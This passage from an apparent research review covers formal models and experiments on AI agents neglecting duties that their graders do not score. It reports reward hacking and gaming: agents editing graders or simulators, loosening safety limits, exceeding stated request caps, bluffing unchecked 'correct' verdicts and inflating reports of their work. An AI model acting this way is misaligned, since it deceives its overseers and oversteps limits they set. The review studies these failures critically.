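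Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the 1991 model to a self-driving car. Rewarding it for arriving quickly is fairly easy, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is hard, so they suggest that the reward for speed may need to be weaker than it could be. This makes sense because letting someone else go first takes time. The same reasoning would not apply to a duty that takes no time, such as keeping an accurate log of the journey.

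### How far can agency models be trusted here?

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, doubted that existing agency models provide much evidence about AI. They were responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that a catastrophe scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano implied extremely large agency rents, which are the gains agents make because principals can't monitor them perfectly.

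Some of their doubts matter less for training. Agency models usually assume that someone can enforce the contract, which might not be true of a very powerful AI system. One commenter replied that for AI, "contract" is a metaphor for the motivations the designer gives the system, so enforcement isn't a problem. This is roughly right for reinforcement learning, because the algorithm changes the parameters whether or not the agent agrees. However, an agent that can alter the grader could still be rewarded on terms the designer didn't intend.

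Carlier and Davidson also noted that agency models assume agents work for pay, whereas AI systems will probably work for people by default. They thought this mattered little, since computing power or some other resource could replace a wage. But it matters a lot for the multitask problem, because a fixed wage is a sensible remedy only if the agent does useful work by default.

A more serious problem is that the principal may understand less than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. But a developer who has never considered that an agent might write special code for the tested dates can't allow for it when choosing the incentive. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that such unawareness is easy to model,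 but that economists pay little attention to such a model because its conclusion follows so immediately. A commenter objected that models can be useful even when their conclusions follow directly, as supply and demand shows.

They also called agency models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can change the conclusions. One reply was that people could make the same complaint about theory in any field. Hanson said that those who think AI differs radically from the cases economists have studied need to argue for that view.

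In the multitask model, the best bonus depends heavily on the sign of one cross term, which we can't assume in advance for a coding agent. But a developer can measure something close to it by running the same agent many times on the same tasks, with and without the instruction to write documentation, and comparing how often it passes the tests. The difference in pass rates estimates S₁ − S₀ before any training, although it doesn't include the effect of interference between shared parameters. A school authority can't run this comparison, because a teacher can't repeat the same week with the same pupils.

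## What do formal models of incomplete AI graders prove?

Formal models prove that an incomplete grader can harm the principal when the agent pursues its score hard enough and the scored duties use up something the unscored duties need. This doesn't show that every incomplete grader causes neglect, because the two main models assume that duties compete in this way.

### A reward that leaves out part of what people want

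Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). A person's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Attribute i can't fall below bᵢ. The person gives an AI agent a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as possible.

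Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, for illustration, that the system starts with 1 unit of each rewarded attribute and 7 of each omitted one, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

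| Stage (illustrative) | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the reward | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Pursuing the reward helps the designer at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce. The last step adds only 0.14 to the reward and lowers utility by 1.86, but the agent still takes it.

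Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This need not be a disaster; in the example, the designer ends up about 2 units of utility below the start.

Their second theorem gives two conditions for much greater harm. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. For any level of utility, however low, the agent will push utility to that level or below if the floor is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the reward includes and whatever method the agent uses.

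To see what the conditions do, take two attributes with s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0 and a reward for s₁ alone. Let utility be:

U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂)

Each extra unit of an attribute then adds less utility than the one before, and each further unit lost subtracts more. Utility starts at −2, with both attributes at zero. If s₂ can fall only to −1, the agent finishes at (1, −1) and utility is about −3.1. If s₂ can fall to −5, utility is about −148. The utility function U = s₁ + s₂ fails the compactness condition. With it, utility would stay at zero however far s₂ could fall, because the agent would gain a unit of s₁ for each equally valuable unit of s₂ it lost.

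Any given floor therefore limits the harm, but the floors of a coding agent's duties differ a lot. At worst, the agent might write no documentation, which is a nuisance. The worst report, a confident claim that unfinished work is finished, could do the developer far more harm.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2020, thought it was correct, but one objected that the results relied heavily on the assumptions of strict increase. In the model, C rises with every attribute, so reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources the agent can use to increase the reward. But if the coding agent has tokens to spare, skipping documentation doesn't help it pass the tests. The *Meta Review* (2020) also mentions concern about whether the results apply to current systems.

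### Three remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest making the agent hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any rise in the reward is also a rise in utility. This may leave no room for improvement. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are already as high as they can be together while diversity and well-being stay at 7. A NeurIPS reviewer added that holding attributes constant can be harmful in a changing world. If the height of a growing tree isn't in the reward, the agent has to keep cutting the tree back.

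Alternatively, the person can watch the agent and change its reward at regular intervals. Even this fails in the worst case, because the agent could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent gives up an omitted attribute only as far as this helps a rewarded one. They also assume that it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. She should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

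(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is roughly how much utility the designer gains from an attribute relative to the resources it takes. At the start of the example, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so she was right to reward revenue and engagement. She erred by leaving the reward unchanged after all four attributes had reached 5.

Combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state. At each step, the person rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest constant. In the example, the agent could first trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. Utility would rise from 16 to its maximum of 20. The proof assumes that U is concave and C is convex, so each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility and takes more resources.

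Both versions that change the reward require someone to know the sensitivities. The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the example of the tree pointed out that calculating them requires the true utility function, and a designer who had that could use it as the reward. In practice, a developer might notice that documentation has become scarce and start rewarding it, which would be a rough version of the remedy without the theorem's guarantee.

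### A complete score can also fail

The philosopher Sven Neth criticized the model in 2026 for considering only rewards that omit an attribute. A reward might instead respond to everything people value, but in a simpler way than their real preferences do. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues studied this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They assumed that training produces an agent whose measure of value rises with every attribute people care about, but perhaps at different rates.

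They then consider the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling, and prove that for each one, some complete measure of value ranks it highest. In the worst case, a powerful agent can therefore push human value down to its lowest level among those states. Their informal account, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, gives the example of a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective puts too much weight on the number of meals, the agent may serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

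In the recommender example, wrong weights can reduce utility more than leaving attributes out. If the reward counted all four attributes but gave revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others, the agent would finish with nearly 10 units of revenue and 0.1 of each of the others. Utility would be about 10.3, compared with 14.1 when the reward left out two attributes.

Cross and colleagues also consider errors about particular outcomes. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches that have four possible combinations of positions. It agrees with people about the value of three combinations but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. This single error is enough to cause a crash because the agent seeks the combination it values most. This is closer to gaming than to neglect, since the agent isn't short of any resource. Their proofs show only that such measures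 of value exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

Marklund and colleagues prove a broader result, which covers any fixed objective that judges an agent only by outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. In their example, an AI system manages the code for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The system loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

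An agent behaving at random would be too incompetent to cause a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The recommender follows a similar pattern, with utility peaking before reward does. Marklund and colleagues are unsure whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

### An agent that partly follows the score

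These results concern agents that pursue a reward to its limit. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, describes an agent that cares partly about the score and partly about what the principal wants. Wang and Huang claim to prove that any optimized AI agent will give too little effort to whatever its grader doesn't cover. They begin with axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny:

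1. The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
2. The grader covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
3. The agent's effort responds to the grader.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort, B.
5. Tools that an agent can combine create new dimensions of quality when they interact.

Treat each dimension as a duty. Effort eᵢ on duty i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and the principal values each unit of that quality at wᵢ. If the grader scores the duty, it gives each unit a reward of rᵢ. The agent divides its effort as if each duty had this effective weight:

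- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the grader scores it
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if the grader does not

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the score, instead of the principal's wishes, drives the agent.

The proof that unscored duties get too little effort starts from the fact that, when total effort is fixed, only the ratios between the weights matter. If every weight were (1 − λ)wᵢ, the agent would therefore divide its effort exactly as the principal wants. Adding λrᵢ to the weights on scored duties makes the agent shift effort to them from the unscored ones. This leaves the principal worse off because the original division was the only optimal one.

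In an illustrative example, the coding agent has four duties, each with w = 1 and quality √e, and the grader scores only the bug fix, with r = 1. With these diminishing returns, the agent's effort on each duty is proportional to the square of that duty's effective weight. At λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for the bug fix and 0.5 for each of the others, so the agent divides its effort in the ratio 1 : 0.25 : 0.25 : 0.25.

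| λ | Effort on the bug fix | Effort on each other duty | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 1% | 36% |

At λ = 0.5, each unscored duty loses over 40% of its effort, but the principal loses only 5.5% of the value. The loss is small because the extra effort on the bug fix makes up for some of what the other duties lose, and each duty still gets the first units of effort, which produce the most. With the same 25% coverage, the principal lost far more value in the cosine calculation, where the agent did no unscored work.

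### What the model builds in

Wang and Huang introduce the effective weights as a separate assumption about behavior rather than deriving them from the axioms, and those weights already favor scored duties over unscored ones. Someone can accept that training changes an agent and still doubt that a reward for fixing bugs pulls effort away from documentation, since the two don't always compete. Wang and Huang allow that work on a scored duty may also improve an unscored one, but they expect this to reduce the problem, not eliminate it.

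The proof also assumes that the agent puts some effort into every duty. If the bug fix is so valuable that the principal would want all the effort to go there anyway, scoring it causes no distortion. This contradicts Wang and Huang's claim that cases where a duty gets no effort strengthen their conclusion.

Because total effort is fixed, the principal in Wang and Huang's model would also do best with no grader. A bonus makes the agent work more in Holmström and Milgrom's model, but here a stronger incentive to score well never increases total effort, and an agent with λ = 0 already does exactly what the principal wants. Weaker incentives therefore have no downside by construction.

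Developers train agents on tests partly because the agents can't yet fix enough bugs. If training also made the agent's effort more productive, that gain could offset the loss. In the example, the gain would have to be equivalent to 12% more effort at λ = 0.5 and to about 2.4 times as much effort at λ = 0.9.

Wang and Huang propose measuring λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. But an agent that has learned to skip documentation may skip it in both conditions. The comparison would then give a λ of zero, even though the score had caused the neglect. Comparing the agent's behavior before and after training would avoid this problem.

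### Can a developer predict which duties will suffer?

Wang and Huang propose a distortion index for each duty, which is the duty's effective weight divided by wᵢ. They say developers could calculate it before deployment. Their Corollary 1(b) incorrectly states that if all duties have the same production function, a scored duty gets too much effort exactly when rᵢ is greater than wᵢ.

Suppose three duties each have w = 1 and quality √e, and λ is 0.5. The grader's rewards are r = 5 for the first duty, r = 1.2 for the second and r = 0 for the third. Their effective weights are 3, 1.1 and 0.5, so they receive 86%, 12% and 2% of the effort. According to the corollary, the second duty should get too much effort, but its 12% is well below the ideal share of a third.

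The mistake is to compare each index with 1 instead of with the other indices. Doubling every effective weight would double every index without moving any effort. In this example, a duty gets too much effort only if its index is above 1.87, the root mean square of the three indices. Corollary 1(c), which predicts too little effort when rᵢ is below wᵢ, fails for the same reason. If the grader in the four-duty example rewarded the bug fix with r = 0.9, the bug fix would still take 55% of the effort instead of the ideal 25%.

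The index correctly ranks duties that are equally valuable and equally easy to produce, so it might still help a developer decide what to check. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) turns the idea into software for examining reward models, which are AI models trained to grade other models' answers. The user lists the dimensions of quality and supplies tests for them, and the software reports how poorly the tests cover each dimension. This avoids the faulty comparison with 1, but we can't tell from low coverage alone how much effort will move. Nadaf's experiments examined two existing reward models, not agents trained on their scores, so they don't show whether the index predicts neglect.

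### Does coverage fall as agents get more tools?

Wang and Huang's second main claim is that coverage falls toward zero as an agent gains tools. Each tool adds at least one duty, which is to use it correctly. Pairs of tools can add more, such as passing the output of a database search correctly to a payment system. If a fraction α of all pairs interact, an agent with T tools has at least this many duties:

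T + αT(T − 1)/2

The number of tool pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, T. If each duty needs its own evaluation and the developer's evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of duties covered approaches zero as T grows. Suppose a fifth of pairs interact and the developer can afford two checks per tool. With 10 tools, there are 19 duties and 20 checks, so every duty can be checked. With 100 tools, there are 1,090 duties and 200 checks, so coverage is 18%. With 1,000 tools, coverage is 2%.

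The arithmetic is right, but it depends on α staying constant as tools are added. Wang and Huang defend this by arguing that if α were 0, the tools would be independent and combining them would be pointless. But α could also fall as tools are added without reaching 0. If each tool interacts with only four others, an agent with T tools has 2T interacting pairs and 3T duties, so two checks per tool cover two-thirds of the duties however many tools there are.

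Each interaction may not need its own evaluation either. A test that asks an agent to book a trip can exercise the search, calendar and payment tools together, and an error in how any two of them interact may make the agent fail. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* models rewards in which a single feature can respond to several aspects of the output at once. With such broad features, there can be outputs that the agent is able to produce but that no reward makes it produce. A test of the whole trip may therefore cover many interactions without making the agent attend properly to each.

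Wang and Huang anticipate this objection in their Remark 5. They reply that an evaluator that judges the whole task but returns one score gives only one dimension of feedback, so its coverage shrinks as the number of duties grows. They confuse the number of scores with the number of duties that affect them. A single score equal to the principal's own valuation, w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, where qᵢ is the quality of duty i, would cover every duty and distort nothing. Such a score is difficult to build, though not because it is a single number, and Cross and colleagues show that one with the wrong weights can do great harm.

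Even if coverage falls as Wang and Huang assume, the harm need not grow. Suppose there is one scored duty, with r = 1 and λ = 0.9, and each unscored duty is worth as much as the scored one. The principal loses 36% of the value with four duties in total and 42% with ten, but 23% with 100 and 4% with 1,000. The loss eventually shrinks because the agent still gives each unscored duty a weight of 0.1, so a thousand of them together outweigh the scored one. The claim that harm grows without bound therefore fails in Wang and Huang's own model.

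They suggest testing the claim by giving the same base model more tools and measuring the quality of its unscored work. More tools can themselves make a task harder or more confusing, so the test would also need to compare agents trained on the score with agents not trained on it, at each number of tools.

### When might an agent weaken its own evaluation?

So far, Wang and Huang's model has treated the grader as fixed. They also offer two conjectures about agents that make their output too complex for the grader to assess accurately, as opposed to agents that edit the grader's code.

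They assume that coverage never improves as agents become more capable, because more capable agents produce longer and more complex work. This is plausible but not certain, since a more capable coding agent might write simpler code or supply a proof that a program can check.

Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent below some threshold of capability puts all its effort into the work, because the first units of effort are so productive. Above the threshold, extra work brings smaller returns, and the agent spends some of its effort on weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture that just above this threshold, a more capable agent may leave the principal worse off, which they call a capability trap.

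They acknowledge that the argument for the threshold is incomplete, because they haven't shown in general how the net benefit of weakening the evaluation changes with capability. A more basic gap is that the agent in their model has no reason to weaken the evaluation. Every scored duty adds to what the agent maximizes, so weakening the evaluation would remove some of that reward and also use up effort. Their partial analysis refers to a payoff from gaming that grows with capability, but the agent's objective contains no such payoff. The conjectures need one, which could arise if, for example, a confused grader gave poor work a higher score.

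## Do trained agents neglect instructions that are not scored?

Trained agents sometimes neglect unscored instructions, mainly when following them lowers the chance of a high score. In experiments without a clear conflict between the instructions and the score, compliance mostly held steady or improved. The clearest cases of neglect come from small models, often on tasks that researchers designed to create this conflict. These cases show that neglect can happen, but not how common it is in ordinary training.

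### What would count as neglect?

An agent that ignores an instruction may never have followed it, so low compliance alone isn't evidence of neglect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), language models given questions in Greek wrote their reasoning in Greek in 0 of 1,000 cases. That doesn't show that any reward had displaced Greek reasoning, because the models may never have reasoned in Greek. METR's finding that maintainers would reject many code changes that pass the tests has the same limitation.

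A proper test measures how often the agent performs the unscored duty before and after training. It also needs a comparison run with the same model and tasks but a different reward. A random reward shows the effect of the training procedure alone, and a reward that includes the duty shows whether the model could have kept performing it. If the narrow reward causes the neglect, performance of the duty should fall further with more training or a tighter token limit, at least until the agent has almost stopped performing it.

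Whether an agent follows an unscored instruction has to be measured by something other than the grader. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a grader that accepts some wrong answers along with the right ones. The complete record of training, including every response and score, would be identical if all the accepted answers were right, so no monitoring program that reads only this record can distinguish the two cases.

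Small changes may also be due to chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times and changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Its accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The language of its reasoning was the same each time, so some measures are much steadier than others.

### Reasoning in the user's language

A person who asks a math question in Ukrainian usually wants to be able to read the reasoning, but a grader that checks only the final answer does not score the language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models with this kind of grader on school math problems translated into five languages. Before training on Ukrainian problems, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B wrote 83% of its words in Ukrainian. Afterwards it wrote 0.3% in Ukrainian and almost all the rest in English, while its accuracy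 rose from 54% to 71%.

The model switched to English during the same stretch of training in which its accuracy jumped. Park and colleagues explain that models occasionally try reasoning in English, get more answers right, and so become more likely to use it again. In a comparison run with an added reward for staying in Ukrainian, the model kept almost entirely to Ukrainian, but its accuracy improved less. This is displacement, and staying in Ukrainian competed with answering correctly because the model was better at math in English.

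The loss depended on the language and the model. Llama's share of Chinese words fell only from 95.5% to 94.1%, and its share of Japanese words from 97.0% to 96.4%. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept using Ukrainian, but its share of Thai words fell from 87% to 8%. Llama and Qwen generally retained languages common in training data better, though this doesn't explain every case.

Harder problems made the loss of Korean much worse. Qwen wrote 94.3% of its words in Korean after 1,000 steps of training on easy Korean problems, and 94.0% after 2,000 steps. When Park and colleagues added harder problems, only 14.5% of its words were in Korean after 2,000 steps. The likely reason is that English helps the model more on hard problems, so the conflict between writing in Korean and answering correctly is stronger.

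Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that an accuracy-only reward reduced language consistency to zero. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on math questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They counted a response as consistent only if both the reasoning and the answer were in the language of the question. The figures below are averages over the five languages.

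| Training | Smaller model: consistent | Smaller model: accurate | Larger model: consistent | Larger model: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24% | 19% | 14% | 55% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0% | 50% | 0% | 66% |
| Small bonus for the right language | 0% | 47% | 76% | 57% |
| Penalty for the wrong language | 99% | 36% | 99% | 57% |

The fall to zero is real, but it started from a low level. Using the question's language was also more of an expectation than a written instruction, since Zhang and colleagues treated adding a language instruction to the prompt as a separate method.

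In the table, the language reward lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one, compared with the accuracy-only reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos nevertheless describe the language reward as repairing the collapse without reducing accuracy. A second round of training with the penalty narrowed the gap to 7 and 4 points, but the accuracy-only models had only one round.

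The small bonus shows that an agent can neglect even a duty that the grader scores, if the score gives it too little weight. A correct answer earned 0.9 and the right language earned 0.1. The accuracies in the table can serve as rough estimates of the chance of a correct answer in English (second row) and in the question's language (last row). For the smaller model, answering in English earns 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 on average, and answering in the question's language earns 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.42. For the larger model, the figures are 0.59 and 0.61. The smaller model should therefore answer in English and the larger one in the question's language, which is roughly what happened.

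Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that reward training brought narrow gains without reducing how often a Qwen model reasoned in Greek. They first taught the model to reason in Greek by training it on examples, then rewarded it for correct answers, the requested answer format and finishing within the token limit. They wrote down the criteria for success and failure in advance. The model reasoned in Greek on 98.0% of Greek questions before the reward training and 98.2% afterwards, compared with 98.1% in a run with random rewards. The share of answers that missed the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%.

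Three features of the experiment may explain why Greek survived. English probably offered little advantage, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos had found no clear difference in accuracy between the original model and versions that reasoned in Greek. The habit was also nearly universal, and under the earlier formula training changes such a habit slowly. The change is proportional to d(1 − d), which is about 0.02 when d is 98%, compared with 0.25 when d is 50%. Finally, the training was light, with one pass through 2,000 prompts. Each reward was tested in only one run, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos limit their conclusion to these conditions.

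### Limits on how the agent does the work

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), agents received explicit instructions that limited how they could do a task, but their reward depended only on the result. In one task, the agent completed jobs using its own computation and requests to an outside service, and the instructions capped the number of requests. The agent could meet the basic goal within the cap but could get more done by exceeding it. Shen selected tasks in which at least one violation earned more reward than any permitted approach, so that following the instructions would conflict with maximizing reward.

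Shen trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, with this reward and another with a penalty for any violation. Each figure below comes from 48 attempts, and a value of 1 means the agent did all the available work.

| Outcome | Before training | Reward for work | Reward for work, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Met the goal without breaking the limit | 73% | 25% | 92% |
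| Amount of work under the limit | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Amount of work with wider permission | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

This is strong evidence of displacement, because the model usually respected the limit before training, violations nearly tripled under the narrow reward, and they fell when the reward included the limit. The agent also did more real work, even when its permission was wide enough to allow that work, so a developer who looked only at the amount of work would see an improvement.

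After the same amount of training, agents broke the limit more often if more of their training tasks contained a conflict. With conflicts in a quarter of the tasks, 19% of attempts broke the limit in a way that earned more reward than any permitted approach. With conflicts in every task, 81% did. But with further training, the agent that saw conflicts in only a quarter of its tasks reached 98%. This fits the earlier prediction that an agent's compliance with a competing duty keeps declining as long as neglecting that duty increases its reward.

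The agent also gamed a task in which it had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. The reward depended on the published reports. After training, the reported score was close to its maximum, but the agent made less progress on the actual repair.

Shen expects real training data to contain similar conflicts, but the experiments don't measure how often they occur. The experiments used a small model and tasks that Shen had checked in advance to confirm they contained a conflict. In an ordinary project, an agent might earn just as much reward by staying within its permissions.

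### Claims and answers that the grader cannot check

Honest reporting can lower a model's score when the grader rewards false reports. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied models that had to say whether a Python function was correct. To report a bug, a model had to give an input on which the function failed, and a program checked that it did. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the grader rewarded the answer "correct" without checking it.

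Suppose the reward pays b for "correct" and r for an input that really exposes a bug. On a function with a bug, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. If the model can find a working input with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty therefore pays when:

pr / b > 1

One of the coding models found a working input 73.5% of the time before this training. By this rule, r had to be at least b/0.735, or about 1.36b, for honesty to be worthwhile.

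Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including code, logic puzzles and math questions that a model could decline to answer. They counted a run as collapsed if the model was honest in at most 20% of the cases where it could bluff. No run that started with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Runs that started well below 1 generally did, but some that started just below 1 did not.

The models that did not collapse got better at proving their honest answers during training, which raised p. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate, so better proofs no longer increased the reward. On one logic task where pr/b started at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed.

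Agents can therefore perform or neglect the same duty depending on how much reward they get for the alternative. Rewarding bug-finding too heavily also did harm. When pr/b was 3, two coding models labeled about half of the correct functions as buggy.

Bluffing is a form of gaming that replaces honest reports. Here the reward was designed to encourage it, whereas in the coding example the report doesn't affect the unit test results.

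A grader can also check only part of an answer. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. By the end of training, 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions passed the grader, but only 2.2% were completely correct.

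Copying the hint is gaming, and it displaced work on the digits that the grader didn't check. But the researchers had put the shortcut in the prompt and had already trained the model on examples of copying. In their simpler mathematical simulations, the result depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, training increased the number of correct answers. When half were wrong, correct answers declined from the beginning.

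Moya and colleagues then added audits that checked whether an accepted answer was entirely correct. They used the results to make the wrong answers less probable, with an adjustment meant to keep the grader's acceptance rate rising as before. Correctness on new questions reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The model could therefore learn the full task with the same partial grader. Checking a quarter probably worked so well because the wrong answers mostly came from one shortcut, so an audit that caught one copied hint also discouraged the others. An agent that can fail in many different ways might need more audits.

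### Following instructions after math training

Many models now train heavily on math, where answers are easy to check. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes them neglect instructions in general. If it does, the problem extends far beyond tasks with a built-in conflict.

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on 7,500 math problems, rewarding them for correct final answers. Before and after training, they tested whether the models followed instructions about length, format, keywords and the like. For each prompt, they generated 32 responses and counted how many followed every instruction.

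The average compliance rate rose for both models on both tests, by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points. But the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses succeeded fell by 3.7 to 11.4 points. The two results are compatible. Suppose, for example, that before training a model follows each of four instructions in 25% of attempts. After training, it follows two of them in 60% of attempts and never follows the other two. Its average has risen to 30%, but it can now follow only half of the instructions.

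The higher average is a spillover for a user who asks once. The instructions that the model stopped following could be cases of displacement, but they could also reflect less varied responses. A model that comes to answer each prompt in only one way will stop following some instructions it used to follow occasionally, even if math and instruction-following don't compete. Wei and colleagues trained each model only once with each reward and had no random-reward comparison, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

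*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that training on about 40,000 math problems improved reasoning but not instruction-following, whether the method was imitation of worked examples or reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that such training weakens a model's ability to follow users' instructions.

Wei and colleagues also reversed the experiment and rewarded models for following instructions, without checking whether the content was correct. The models then solved fewer competition math problems, whether they had 4 attempts or 32. Their responses increasingly began with an answer instead of step-by-step work. The instruction checks gave no credit for careful working, and a direct answer satisfied them at least as well.

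Math and instruction-following competed in experiments by Wei and colleagues. When they used this instruction reward to train a model that had already trained on math, its math performance dropped sharply. A penalty for moving away from the math-trained model could largely prevent the drop, but the version that did so also had the smallest gain in instruction-following.

Trained agents don't always neglect what isn't scored. *VerIF* (2025) also used reinforcement learning to improve instruction-following, but math and language understanding didn't get worse and may have improved slightly. The training examples were all single exchanges in English, yet the model also got better at following instructions in other languages and in longer conversations. Whether the same two skills compete can therefore depend on the training setup.

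### Could something else explain the falls?

Before training, Llama wrote mostly in Ukrainian and Shen's agent respected the limit in 73% of attempts. Since both agents could follow these instructions, lack of ability does not explain why they later stopped.

The evidence points more to a change in what the models choose to do than to their forgetting how to follow unscored instructions. After honesty collapsed on one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a simple classifier fitted before training could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity, so the model still represented the answer it had stopped reporting.

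Wei and colleagues found something similar in math. On competition problems, training changed the model's next-token probabilities 10 to 107 times as much at the first token of a response as in the middle. Controlling how a response began changed how often the model reached a correct answer. Training on instructions had therefore mostly taught the model a worse way to start a response, and the model probably still had much of its mathematical skill.

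A more serious alternative is that agents barely use the task description. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from partway through simulated household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could ask what the task was, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81% of responses on the household tasks, 37% on the science tasks and 95% on the shopping tasks. It did so most often when recent events suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object after carrying it to a shelf.

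Training made this worse. Liu, Lin and colleagues trained seven models to imitate recorded actions and tracked their attention, a measure of how heavily a model draws on each part of its input. Attention to the task description declined overall. They then changed the task so that the recorded action was wrong, for example by asking for a red product instead of a blue one. In most settings, models with more training were more likely to choose the recorded action anyway. A model trained with reinforcement learning changed in the same direction.

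Imitation training has no grader and no measured criteria, yet it made these models less responsive to instructions. If the next step is usually clear from the situation, a model can learn to take that step without using the instructions. This could also explain some of the decline in compliance after reinforcement learning.

This can't fully explain Shen's results. The agents with and without the penalty learned by the same method and received the same kind of instructions, but only the agent without the penalty broke the limit more often than before. The agent with the penalty also adjusted to changes in its permissions. In one pair of tasks that differed only in the limit, it made 9 outside requests under the lower limit and 17 under the higher one. The reward therefore affected whether the agent kept using the instruction. The neglect may still happen through inattention, since a reward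 for work alone gives no credit for reading the limit.

### Which duties competed?

| Study | What the reward covered | Unscored duty | Did the duties compete? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Correct answers | Reasoning in the user's language | Yes, when the model did better in English | Displacement in some languages, little change in others |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers | Replying in the user's language | Yes | Displacement, from a low starting level |
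| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Correct, finished answers in the right format | Reasoning in Greek | Probably very little | Narrow gains |
| Shen | Amount of work | A stated limit | Yes, by design | Displacement |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Unchecked claims and proven bugs | Honest verdicts | Yes, when bluffing paid more | Displacement through gaming |
| Moya and colleagues | The last two digits | The other digits | Yes, because of the hint | Displacement through gaming |
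| Wei and colleagues | Math answers | Following instructions | Unclear | Spillover on average, possible displacement for some prompts |
| *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* | Math answers | Following instructions | Unclear | Narrow gains or displacement |
| Wei and colleagues | Following instructions | Solving math problems | Yes | Displacement |
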